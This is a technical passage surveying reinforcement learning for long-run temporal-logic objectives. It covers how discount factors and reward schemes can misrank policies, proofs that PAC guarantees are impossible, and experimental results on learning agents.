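There are finitely many positional policies, so when γ is above some threshold, every optimal one maximises the satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues use a threshold above which each policy's value must be within half a certain gap of its satisfaction probability, where the gap is the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. This gap depends on the transition probabilities, as do n and the number of visits on failing runs.

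In their case studies, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99. These discount factors rank the three patrol routes correctly, giving X a value of 0.91, Y 0.50 and Z 0.60. But if the robot breaks down on Y with probability 0.0005 per step instead of 0.01, Y's value rises to 0.95, and the robot chooses Y even though it is certain to break down there eventually.

### One discount factor and a chance of termination

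Using two or more fixed discount factors, all below 1, does not get around the impossibility proofs, which assume a single one. The construction by Alur and colleagues described earlier turns these factors into a single one plus a chance that the run ends.

Applying this construction to the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues gives a single discount factor of γ. At each visit to the goal, the run ends with probability 1 − γ_B/γ, and otherwise the agent earns γ/γ_B times the original reward. For γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, the run ends with probability 0.0099 at each visit, and otherwise the agent earns 0.0101 instead of 0.01.

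For any fixed pair of factors below 1, the scheme is therefore an ordinary discounted reward in a slightly larger environment. The continuity argument for the four-state environment with a queue covers such modifications, so for every fixed pair, the scheme fails for some transition probabilities. This is consistent with the limit theorem, which keeps the environment fixed while the discount factors tend to 1. Alur and colleagues note that in practice people set ζ to a large default value.

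### Discounting only at the goal

The theorem about several discount factors requires all of them to be below 1, so it doesn't apply if γ is exactly 1 between visits. In that case the scheme coincides with the ζ construction, as Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) prove in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* by comparing two ways of counting visits.

In the first, each visit earns 1 and then ends the run with probability 1−ζ. In the second, the run never ends, but the rewards for successive visits are 1, ζ, ζ² and so on. The two have the same average return, because the run is still going after i visits with probability ζ^i. A run with k visits in the original environment earns

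1 + ζ + … + ζ^(k−1) = (1−ζ^k)/(1−ζ).

This quantity multiplied by 1−ζ is the probability of reaching the target in the original construction. In practice, rewarding the agent at each visit helps because reaching the target usually takes a long time when ζ is close to 1.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, use the same return, which they call eventual discounting, and bound the error for every discount factor γ. The return discounts by γ at each goal visit and does not discount the time between visits. Let m be the largest expected number of goal visits on failing runs, over all deterministic positional policies. The satisfaction probability of a return-maximising policy is then within 2m·ln(1/γ) of the best possible.

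A successful run earns the maximum return, while a failing run with k visits earns a fraction 1−γ^k of it, which is at most k·log(1/γ). Returns can therefore only overestimate the satisfaction probability. Because the error goes in one direction, the factor 2 is unnecessary, and m·log(1/γ) is a valid bound.

In the patrol, m is 100 because of Y. At γ = 0.99 the published bound is about 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1, γ must be at least 0.9995. Voloshin and colleagues point out that m is finite when there are finitely many policies to consider, but may be infinite otherwise, because there may then be failing policies that visit the goal any number of times before they fail.

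Standard algorithms estimate values with the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They rely on this equation having a unique solution. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that it may have several when one of the two discount factors is 1, as happens when the discount between visits is removed.

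The patrol is a simple example. After a breakdown, the robot stays in the same state with no reward and no discount, so the equation for that state's value u is u = u. Any number satisfies it. With γ_B = 0.99, the equation for Y is

v = 0.01 + 0.99(0.99v + 0.01u).

The correct value u = 0 gives v = 0.503, but u = 1 gives v = 1. An algorithm that starts with every estimate at 1 would never lower its estimate for the broken robot, so it would rate Y as highly as a route certain to succeed.

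Xuan and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if the value is 0 in every goal-free set of states in which a run can settle. Setting all initial estimates to 0 ensures this, because updates within such a set then leave them at 0. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) notes that the usual proof of convergence also needs a discount at every update, which is missing when γ is 1.

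### Choosing the parameter from partial knowledge

A designer can choose these parameters without knowing all the transition probabilities. Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, suggest basing them on three expected values. C is the expected number of goal visits before a run settles where it will fail. N is the expected number of steps between visits once a run has settled where it will succeed, and D is the expected number of steps away from the goal before it settles there. In a version of the scheme with two discount factors, they set the largest reward per visit to 1/C and the discount factor between visits to 1 − 1/(CN + D).

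For the patrol, C and N are both 100 and D is 0, which gives γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99. With these values, X narrowly beats Y but loses to Z, as the table shows. The suggested values are therefore not always sufficient. They do not account for the gap between satisfaction probabilities, on which the proof by Hahn and colleagues relies.

A designer who accepts a nearly optimal policy does not need this gap. The inequalities for the ζ construction imply that if a positional policy maximizes the probability of reaching the target, its satisfaction probability is within (1−ζ)F of the best possible. The designer still needs a bound on F.

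Suppose the environment, including the automaton if there is one, has at most n states, and every possible transition has probability at least b. From any state, a run then settles within n−1 steps with probability at least b^(n−1). The expected number of steps before it settles, and hence F, is at most (n−1)/b^(n−1). The designer can therefore choose ζ knowing only n and b.

The resulting ζ may be extremely close to 1. For ten states and b = 0.1, the bound on F is 9 billion, so guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 requires 1−ζ to be about 10^(−11). The exponent in the bound accounts for environments where a robot must succeed at nine risky steps in a row and return to the start after each failure.

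No such lower bound b holds in the impossibility proofs, because the chance of leaving the queue in the four-state environment and the chance of a breakdown on Y in the patrol can both be arbitrarily small. If a designer uses a bound on the probabilities instead of their exact values, the discount factor still depends on the environment.

### A sequence of discount factors

When no bound is available, an algorithm can try larger and larger discount factors. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* combines this idea with the reward machine described earlier, which turns the objective into a long-run average reward without using the transition probabilities. Pairing the machine with the environment gives an ordinary average-reward problem, which the algorithm solves through a sequence of discounted problems.

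In round k, the method sets γ = 1 − 1/k and runs a standard learning algorithm for discounted rewards. With probability at least 1 − 1/k², this produces a positional policy whose discounted return is within 1/k of the best possible.

The paper proves that, with probability 1, all policies from some round onward are optimal for the average reward, and therefore also for the original objective. The argument has three steps:

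1. A policy's discounted return is roughly its average reward divided by 1−γ, or k times its average reward. If its average is lower than the best by g, its return in round k eventually falls short by roughly gk.
2. The permitted error in round k is only 1/k. Since there are finitely many positional policies, there is a round after which no policy with a suboptimal average is within the permitted error.
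3. The learning algorithm may still fail in some rounds. The expected number of failures is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many.

If the ramp works with probability 0.1, the road succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt, and each step at the dock earns a reward of 1, then the road is optimal in every round after the 111th. If the road succeeds with probability 0.0001 instead, it is optimal only after round 1,111. The algorithm does not need either number as input, but it also cannot detect whether it has passed the round after which the road is optimal.

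The impossibility theorem applies to each round separately. For every k, there is an environment in which a policy that maximises the discounted return at γ = 1 − 1/k is suboptimal for the objective. But in every environment, the policies are optimal with probability 1 after some round. The two statements are compatible because that round depends on the environment, and no single round is late enough for all environments.

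## Proofs about learning from samples

A method that tries larger and larger discount factors eventually finds an optimal policy, but nobody can tell when it has done so. Before putting a robot to work, one would like a guarantee that holds after a known amount of training. Discounted reward allows such guarantees because its value hardly depends on the distant future, which is also why it cannot express recurrence or persistence. No learning algorithm can offer such a guarantee for recurrence and persistence, whether or not it uses rewards.

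### A guarantee fixed in advance

A learning algorithm chooses actions, observes the next states, and can reset the system to the starting state. Its samples are random, so they may be unrepresentative, and there are only finitely many, so its policy may be slightly worse than the best one.

A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") allows for both problems. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability β. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the best possible. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee if, in every environment, it outputs an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1−β after N samples. N may depend on ε, β, the objective, and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. The algorithm is efficient if N is at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/β and the numbers of states and actions.

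Alur and colleagues use a version that counts mistakes. The algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and with probability at least 1−β, at most N of these policies are not ε-optimal.

### Why discounted reward is learnable

The simulation lemma, which Alur and colleagues credit to Kearns and Singh, states that a small error in the estimated transition probabilities changes the discounted value of a policy only slightly. It is easy to prove a version with an explicit bound. Suppose that for every state and action, the estimates move a total probability of at most δ from some next states to others. We can then run the true and the estimated environment side by side so that, as long as they have agreed so far, they agree on the next state with probability at least 1−δ. If they first disagree at step t, their returns differ by at most a fraction γ^t of the maximum. On average, the difference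 is therefore at most

δ + δ(1−δ)γ + δ(1−δ)²γ² + … = δ/(1 − γ(1−δ)),

which is at most δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 1% of the maximum return.

A learner can therefore estimate the probabilities and choose the best policy for its estimates. This policy falls short of the true optimum by at most 2δ/(1−γ), because the learner may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one. Suppose there are four states and two actions, γ is 0.99, and the user accepts a loss of 10% of the maximum return with a failure probability of 10%. Then δ = 0.0005 is small enough. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far observed frequencies stray from true probabilities, shows that about 52 million samples of each action in each state suffice. Better algorithms need far fewer, but even this crude number does not depend on the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.999, the same calculation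 gives 5.2 billion, so this guarantee requires more samples when the effective horizon is longer.

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a more general reason, which covers every objective whose value a program can compute to any desired precision by reading enough of a history. For any tolerance, there is a number H such that the first H steps of any history determine its value to within that tolerance. The learner can compute H and look for the best policy over H steps. For a discounted return, H is essentially the effective horizon. The proofs about single histories used this same property, continuity, to show that a discounted return cannot separate histories that meet GF goal from those that do not.

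### An arbitrarily small error that causes certain failure

The simulation lemma has no counterpart for safety. In the earlier example from Alur and colleagues with one safe and one unsafe action, lowering both probabilities from 1 to 1−δ makes the unsafe action optimal. A learner whose estimates are off by δ therefore chooses the unsafe action and fails with certainty, however small δ is.

A learner that uses plain observed frequencies would avoid this mistake, because an impossible event always has frequency 0. But it could make the opposite mistake and treat a rare event as impossible. No estimation method reliably prevents that, as Alur and colleagues show in their proof that safety has no PAC algorithm.

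Suppose a robot stands on a scaffold. At each step, it can stay or cross to another scaffold, from which it cannot return. In World 1, the starting scaffold is solid, and the other collapses with probability δ at each step. In World 2, the reverse is true. After a collapse, the robot stays in a ditch forever.

For ε below 1/2, no policy is ε-optimal in both worlds. To be ε-optimal in World 1, a policy must keep the robot on the starting scaffold forever with probability at least 1−ε. Under the same policy in World 2, the robot falls with probability at least 1−ε, although crossing immediately would certainly have kept it safe.

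The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a PAC algorithm exists. Let N be its limit on the number of bad policies for β = 0.1 and some ε below 1/2, and consider the first 2N+1 policies it outputs.
2. Since N does not depend on δ, we can choose δ so small that the first 2N+1 samples contain no collapse with probability at least 0.9. If N is a million, δ = 1/20,000,000 is small enough.
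3. In World 1, at most N of these policies are bad with probability at least 0.9. So with probability at least 0.8, the learner sees no collapse and most of its policies are ε-optimal for World 1. The same holds in World 2 for policies that are ε-optimal there.
4. Until a collapse happens, both worlds look the same as a world in which both scaffolds are solid. If the algorithm runs there, most of its policies must be ε-optimal for World 1 with probability at least 0.8, and most must be ε-optimal for World 2 with probability at least 0.8. These events must overlap, because their probabilities add up to more than 1. But if both happened in the same run, some policy would be ε-optimal in both worlds, which is impossible.

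The proof also works for persistence and recurrence. The robot cannot leave the ditch once it falls in, so "always safe from some point on" requires that it never fall. If both scaffolds have the goal label and the ditch does not, visiting the goal infinitely often also requires that it never fall.

The argument does not depend on how the algorithm learns, so it also rules out PAC guarantees for learners that work on the objective directly instead of on a reward. Earlier proofs left that possibility open. Alur and colleagues also conclude that long-run average reward has no PAC algorithm, because it can express safety. Average rewards can express recurrence and persistence without knowledge of the transition probabilities, but they lack the learning guarantee that discounted rewards have.

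With a reward of 1 per safe step, discounted at γ = 0.99, and δ = 1/20,000,000, every policy earns more than 99.999% of the maximum in both worlds. The learner can therefore be near-optimal without finding out which scaffold is solid.

### Which objectives have a PAC algorithm

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) proved that an objective in linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic that includes the operators F and G, has an efficient PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary. An objective is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any history settle whether the history meets the objective. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is finitary, but "reach the dock" is not.

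If the objective is finitary, the learner can remember the labels it has seen and receive a reward when those labels meet the objective. This turns the task into a problem with a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

The proof of the other direction uses two environments in which an agent waits in a state with two actions. Both actions usually leave it there, but with a small probability x, one leads to a good region and the other to a bad region. The agent can never leave either region. The environments differ only in which action leads to which region.

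If the agent has never seen an exit, it has no information about which environment it is in. In at least one of the two, its policy is then ε-optimal with probability at most 1/2, for ε below 1/2. The chance of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1−x)^N, so in that environment the algorithm fails with probability at least (1−x)^N/2. To keep this below β, it needs

N ≥ log(2β)/log(1−x).

For β = 0.1, the learner needs at least 161 samples at x = 0.01, 1,609 at x = 0.001, and about 1.6 million at x = 0.000001. No fixed N is enough for every x. The bound also applies to a learner that can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

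For recurrence, the good region has the goal label, and the waiting state and the bad region do not. A history then meets GF goal exactly when the agent reaches the good region. The same construction works for persistence with the label "safe". In general, the construction needs a failing history that could still have succeeded after any number of steps, or a successful one that could likewise still have failed. Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary LTL objective has such a history.

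They also conjecture that the relaxed objectives behind published reward schemes are PAC-learnable when their parameters are fixed. For the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with two fixed discount factors below 1, the conjecture follows from the simulation lemma, because the scheme is equivalent to an ordinary discounted reward in a slightly larger environment. But the conjecture is false for the ζ construction of Hahn and colleagues, in which each visit to the goal ends the run at a target with probability 1−ζ. In the two environments above, an agent in the good region reaches the target with probability 1, and an agent in the bad region never reaches it. The same lower bound on N therefore applies for every ζ between 0 and 1.

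### What extra knowledge buys

The lower bound on N can be arbitrarily large because x can be arbitrarily small. Suppose instead that the designer knows a minimum probability p_min for every possible transition. Not observing a transition is then evidence that it is impossible. After n attempts, the chance of having missed a possible transition is at most (1−p_min)^n. For p_min = 0.01, this falls below 0.1% after 688 attempts.

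*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) uses such a bound to remove what it calls the "rare-transition barrier". It considers a fixed policy that is certain to reach a target from every state. From each state outside the target, some possible transition brings the agent one step closer. If p_min is known, the learner can calculate in advance how many samples it needs to observe these transitions with high probability.

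Knowing only which transitions are possible would not be enough. In the earlier queue that can lead to either the dock or the ditch, the chance of success depends on the ratio of two probabilities. If both are tiny, the learner will probably see neither event in N samples. With a lower bound on both, it can work out how many samples it needs to estimate the ratio.

A designer may instead know how long the relevant events take. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Fu and Topcu whose guarantee depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state, often called its mixing time. Palasamudram and colleagues mention another guarantee for reachability that depends on an expected distance to the target.

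A distance helps because it gives a time limit, which makes the objective finitary and hence PAC-learnable. Suppose that under an optimal policy, the runs that reach the target take D steps on average. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of them take more than D/ε steps, so the policy that is best at reaching the target within D/ε steps is within ε of the best policy without a time limit. On a road that succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt, D is 1,000, so 10,000 steps are enough for ε = 0.1.

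### Guessing the missing bound

If the designer does not know p_min, the learner can guess it and keep lowering the guess. Palasamudram and colleagues use this idea for reachability in their paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2^k, and it uses 1/2^k as both the tolerance and the failure probability.

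In each stage, the algorithm simulates many runs and makes a low estimate of each transition probability by subtracting a margin of error from the observed frequency. It then computes a lower value for each state by treating the probability these estimates leave unassigned as certain failure, and an upper value by treating it as certain success. During the simulations, the algorithm mostly chooses actions with the highest upper value, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring.

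If two states lead only to each other, both can keep an upper value of 1 indefinitely, although neither leads to the target. The algorithm therefore merges each end component (a set of states in which the agent can stay forever) into a single state. Before merging, it repeats each action that seems to stay inside the component until, if the guessed p_min is correct, any way out would very probably have appeared in the samples.

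The algorithm's early guesses can be wrong. At stage 3, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/8. With an error margin of 0.1%, it concludes that the slow road is a dead end after 52 failed attempts. If the road succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt, 52 failures in a row have a probability of 95%, so the algorithm will usually make this mistake.

The proof shows that such mistakes eventually stop:

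1. At some stage, 1/2^k is no larger than the true p_min. From then on, with enough simulations in each stage, the stage's policy is within 1/2^k of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
2. There are finitely many positional policies, so there is a gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, every policy within the tolerance is exactly optimal.
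3. The failure probabilities 1/2^k have a finite sum, so, as with the sequence of discount factors, only finitely many stages fail, with probability 1. After some finite stage, the algorithm therefore outputs only optimal policies.

Suppose the ramp works with probability 0.1 and the road succeeds with probability 0.001 per attempt. The gap is 0.9, and the guess first falls below p_min at stage 10. With probability at least 0.998, all policies from stage 10 onward are optimal. If the road succeeds with probability 0.0001 instead, the guess is low enough only from stage 14. The learner is not given the road's success probability, so it cannot determine whether it has reached the required stage.

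Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the gap for environments with rational transition probabilities. Let D now be the largest common denominator needed for the transition probabilities of any one action in any one state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the satisfaction probabilities of two positional policies are equal or differ by at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|)·2^(−2|S|). For the ramp and the road, with three states, two actions and D = 1,000, the guaranteed gap is only about 4×10^(−42). A designer who knew D could use this bound to find a sufficient stage, but it would be stage 138 instead of stage 10.

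The number of simulations that the proof requires is even less practical, and the paper calls it "astronomically large". For the slow road at stage 10, the formula for how often the learner must sample each transition gives a number with about 50,000 digits, because it has to allow for estimation errors that multiply along a path of more than 8,000 steps.

The method extends from reachability to recurrence and persistence because the agent only has to maximise its chance of reaching states from which it can meet the objective with certainty. This is also true when the probabilities are known. The set of these states depends only on which transitions are possible.

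Palasamudram and colleagues describe their guarantee as stronger than that of the method with a sequence of discount factors, which they say only makes the values converge. But if an algorithm outputs only positional policies, convergence of the values already implies that every policy it outputs after some point is optimal, because there are finitely many such policies. Their result does add an explanation of when this happens, in terms of the environment's p_min and gap.

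### Changing the objective

Instead of adding assumptions about the environment, one can let events in the distant future count for less. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003), in *Discounting the future in systems theory*, argue that for a system with no planned end, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. They develop discounted versions of long-run properties and show that small changes to a system change the values of these properties only slightly. A program can also compute these values to any desired precision.

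The other reason is that models are inexact. *Model checking discounted temporal properties* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2005) calls ordinary temporal logic "fragile" because a small change in a model can make a true statement false. If engineers know a collapse probability only to within 0.001, they cannot tell a solid scaffold from one that is certain to collapse eventually. A claim that the robot will stay safe forever with probability 1 then depends on precision that the model does not have.

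*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* applies this idea to learning. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and a history receives a score between 0 and 1 instead of being judged true or false. "Eventually goal" scores λ^n if the goal first occurs at step n. "Always safe" scores 1−λ^n if the first unsafe step is step n, and 1 if every step is safe.

For persistence, a history's score is that of its best uninterrupted safe stretch. When both operators use the same λ, a stretch that starts at step n and lasts m steps scores λ^n(1−λ^m). For recurrence, the same formula applies to stretches without the goal, and the history's score is 1 minus the highest result, which rewards early and frequent visits to the goal.

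All these objectives have PAC algorithms. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, the first 459 steps determine the score to within 0.01, so the learner only needs to find a good policy for those steps. Finite memory is enough for an exactly optimal policy when all the operators share one discount factor, but the policy may need unlimited memory when the factors differ, because it then has to balance quantities that shrink at different rates.

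However, the new scores can rank histories contrary to the original objective. At λ = 0.99, discounted persistence gives 0.634 to a history that is safe only for the first 100 steps and 0.366 to one that is safe only after them. A reward of 1 per safe step gives the same scores. Discounted recurrence has the same problem. It gives 0.376 to a history that visits the goal every 100 steps forever, starting at step 0, and 0.634 to one that visits the goal at each of the first 100 steps and never again.

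In the discounted logic, a conjunction receives the lower of its two parts' scores, so even a contradiction can score well. For example, no history is both always safe and eventually unsafe, but a history that first becomes unsafe at step 69 scores about 0.5 for that conjunction.

Replacing discounting with a fixed time limit would also make the objective learnable, but it would remove the distinction between recurrence (GF p) and persistence (FG p). *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* points out that both formulas mean the same thing on a finite history, namely that p holds at the last step.

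The case for discounting is strongest when the system has a limited service life and the designer can choose λ to match it. If a robot will be scrapped after 1,000 steps, it does not matter whether it would have failed at step 10,000. But a controller that acts once a second for 30 years takes about 950 million steps. If a failure after 15 years is to reduce the score for "always safe" by at least a tenth, λ must be within about five billionths of 1. With that λ and a tolerance of 1%, the effective horizon covers the full 30 years. PAC guarantees still exist, but the learner has to plan over hundreds of millions of steps.

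With a smaller λ, the learner can meet its guarantee without discovering a slow but certain failure. A scaffold that collapses with probability 1/100,000 per step will eventually collapse with probability 1. At λ = 0.99, staying on it has an expected score of 0.999 for "always safe", compared with 1 for a solid scaffold. A learner with a tolerance of 1% may choose either scaffold.

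## Experiments with learning agents

The theorems about choosing γ or ζ assume an agent that maximises its return exactly. A learning agent can only estimate returns, so it may miss the right policy even when that policy has the highest return, because its advantage over other policies is too small to detect. Experiments show such failures, as well as others where the discount factor is too low.

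### A difference too small to learn

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues tested their ζ construction, in which each visit to the goal ends the run at a target with probability 1−ζ, on "deferred", an environment with 41 states and a single decision. Action a leads into a chain of states with a goal visit at every step, but no visits occur after the chain. Action b leads through a chain with no goal visits to a region where goal visits continue forever. The satisfaction probability is therefore 0 for a and 1 for b.

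Q-learning was run five times for each value of ζ, with 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. Q-learning keeps an estimated value for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Here the value is the probability of reaching the target. When two actions have nearly the same estimated value, the program chooses between them at random. For small ζ, the learned policy chose at random in this way and satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, that probability jumped to 1.

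In theory, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in this environment, because b reaches the target with probability 1 and a with a lower probability. But the difference may be tiny. Suppose that the chain after a has 20 goal visits, which would fit the 41 states. A run then gets through the chain without ending at the target with probability ζ^20. Even if the agent chose a in all 20,000 episodes, it would see the following number of failures on average:

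| ζ | Probability that a reaches the target | Expected failures in 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.9992 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 2,432 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 16,358 |
| 0.9999 | 0.002 | 19,960 |

At ζ = 0.5, the training data would almost certainly contain no sign that *a* fails. A larger ζ makes the failures visible but success harder to observe. At ζ = 0.9999, an agent that visits the goal on all 80 steps of an episode has only a 0.8% chance of reaching the target.

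The estimated value of *a* fell gradually as ζ increased, reaching 0 at ζ = 0.9999. But the satisfaction probability of the learned policy changed in a single jump, so someone who tuned ζ by watching only this probability would see no improvement before then.

Hahn and colleagues tested 21 models, including their two counterexamples to the 2014 scheme. A model checker, a program with access to the true transition probabilities, confirmed the maximum satisfaction probabilities the learner had found. In 19 models this maximum is 1, so every ζ is large enough in theory. These 19 results show that the method can learn, but they give little evidence of how large ζ must be when no policy is certain to succeed.

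### Rare transitions

Yang and colleagues measured how many samples existing algorithms need when an important transition is rare. They used the environment from their lower-bound proof, where one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, each with probability p per step. The objective was to reach the good state, which the agent then never leaves.

The experiments tested the reward schemes of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues for five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001, with 10 to 100,000 training steps. For each combination, training was repeated until the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of optimal could be estimated with a standard deviation of at most 0.01. For the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, this probability rose from 0 to 1 as training continued, but it rose later for smaller p. The other schemes gave similar results, as did a second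 environment, adapted from a case study in the 2014 paper, with p between 0.9 and 0.6.

Yang and colleagues describe the growth in samples as exponential. However, they lowered p by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth proportional to 1/p would also look exponential across the settings. Their theoretical lower bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p.

Discounting does not cause the failures in the first environment. Only one action can lead to the good state, so always taking it maximises the discounted return for every γ between 0 and 1. Changing γ would therefore not help a learner that has not yet seen an exit.

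Palasamudram and colleagues tested their staged algorithm, which learns reachability without rewards, on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a time limit of 36 hours. They used a practical version that does not run the enormous number of simulations the proof requires. The policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2, when the algorithm still assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/4.

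In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, a classic problem about processes that compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2 onward. The algorithm could not confirm this until much later, because its lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability only began to converge around stage 16, when the assumed minimum is 1/65,536.

Palasamudram and colleagues take these results as evidence that good and bad policies differ by more in practice than in the worst case. This is plausible for the nine benchmarks, but the result depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the slow road described earlier, for example, the assumed minimum is low enough only from stage 10 onward. One of the nine benchmarks, Zeroconf, has a listed best possible satisfaction probability of 0. If that value is exact, every policy is optimal and the benchmark doesn't test the choice of policy.

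### When the discount factor is too low

Shao and Kwiatkowska varied the discount factor. In their "probabilistic gate" environment, an agent must eventually stay in cells labelled "a" forever and never enter a cell labelled "c". It can either enter a row that offers about ten early rewards but ends in permanent failure, or go to a gate that lets it through at random and then reach a cell where it succeeds by staying.

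In one version of the scheme with two discount factors, γ applies to steps without a reward. The rewards increased with the number of goal visits, up to a maximum of U. The agent learned the optimal policy with γ = 0.99 and U = 0.1, but not with γ = 0.9 or U = 0.5. Each experiment consisted of 100 runs.

A rough calculation explains both failures. A reward of r multiplies everything that comes later by 1−r, so a run through the failing row collects about 40% of the maximum return at U = 0.1 and more than 90% at U = 0.5. The successful route has up to ten steps without a reward. Ten such steps multiply its return by 0.90 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.35 at γ = 0.9, and the agent also has to get through the gate. The failing row can therefore have the higher return with either of the two bad settings. More training would not help, because it would only make the agent's estimates of these returns more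 accurate.

The more cautious values γ = 0.995 and U = 0.01 worked as well as the original ones. Shao and Kwiatkowska conclude that a designer with limited knowledge of the environment can choose cautious values. The experiment supports this for moderate changes, since raising γ from 0.99 to 0.995 only doubles the effective horizon. It does not show that γ = 0.99 is large enough for environments with different delays and risks. If the successful route had 200 steps without a reward instead of ten, its return at γ = 0.99 would fall to at most 13% of the maximum, and the failing row would again have the higher return.

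Shao and Kwiatkowska also compared their method with three earlier ones. In one environment, an agent on a slippery 8×8 frozen lake had to visit one of two camps infinitely often without falling into a hole. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and sideways otherwise. Two versions of their method converged after about 150,000 training steps, while the earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In another environment, an office with icy patches, the agent could choose between two patrol tasks, and their method again learned faster.

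The speedup on the lake came mainly from updating more estimates after each real step. The agent also worked out what would have happened if the automaton that tracks the objective had been in each of its other states, and updated the estimates for those states too. One of the fast versions is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with these extra updates, so faster learning does not necessarily mean a better way of discounting.

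Bozkurt and colleagues themselves used a much larger γ of 0.99999 for two tasks in which a robot slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. In the first, it had to settle in one of two kinds of safe cells and never enter an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, it chose a longer route that was certain to succeed over a short one with a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. In the second, it had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to notify an adult if the baby woke up. Pairing the environment with the automaton gave 940 states, and the robot learned a suitable patrol for this task too.

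The episodes in these experiments lasted only 100 and 1,000 steps, although the effective horizon at γ = 0.99999 is about 460,000 steps for a tolerance of 1%. Such short episodes can work because Q-learning updates each value using the estimated value of the next state, so information about distant rewards can spread through the estimates over many episodes. This requires that the algorithm not treat the last step of an episode as the end of the task.

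### Episodes that end early

In some tasks, an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) studies this case for several agents learning at the same time. Each agent has its own objective for a finite episode and receives a single reward at the end, 1 if the episode met the objective and 0 otherwise.

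If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected return is γ^H times the satisfaction probability, so discounting does not change the ranking of policies. If success ends the episode at step T, however, the return is γ^T, so discounting favors policies that succeed quickly.

For example, suppose a courier has a quick route that succeeds with probability 0.6 after 10 steps and a careful one that succeeds with probability 0.9 after 100 steps. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return is 0.54 for the quick route and 0.33 for the careful one. The careful route has the higher return only if γ is above 0.9955. Running every episode for the same number of steps and giving the reward only at the end would remove the bias toward the quick route at any γ above 0.

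Adalat and colleagues also prove a bound on the bias. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, a success is worth at least γ^H and at most 1. To keep the return within ξ of the satisfaction probability for every policy, it is therefore enough to choose

γ ≥ (1−ξ)^(1/H).

If γ is close enough to 1 and the other agents' policies are fixed, a policy that maximises the return has a satisfaction probability within ξ of the best possible. This is because the return never exceeds the satisfaction probability, and for the policy with the highest satisfaction probability it is at most ξ lower. For episodes of up to 256 steps and ξ = 0.05, γ must be at least 0.9998. At γ = 0.99, a success at step 256 would add only 0.076 to the return.

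Adalat and colleagues used γ = 0.99 or γ = 1 in their experiments. Setting γ = 1 removes the bias, and it is safe here because a finite episode has a finite return. Neither choice works for recurrence and persistence, because the bound on γ tends to 1 as H grows, and a task without an end has no H.

### Testing long-run objectives in finite time

No finite run can confirm that a goal will occur infinitely often or that a robot will stay safe forever. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 100 million chance of breaking down permanently at each step. A test of 1,000 episodes with 1,000 steps each would have a 99% chance of showing no breakdown, although the robot is certain to break down eventually.

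Shao and Kwiatkowska avoid this problem by giving the learned policy and the true transition probabilities to the model checker PRISM, which computes the satisfaction probability exactly. This works even for recurrence and persistence, but it requires probabilities that the learner does not know, so it can be used on benchmarks and not for a robot in an unknown environment.

Adalat and colleagues instead use objectives that can be decided within a finite episode. In one of their eight games, two players choose between hunting a stag together and hunting a hare for 20 rounds. The objective is that at some point both choose the stag twice in a row, and that from then on they always make the same choice. Meeting this objective in an endless game would require permanent coordination, but here players can meet it by first coordinating in rounds 19 and 20.

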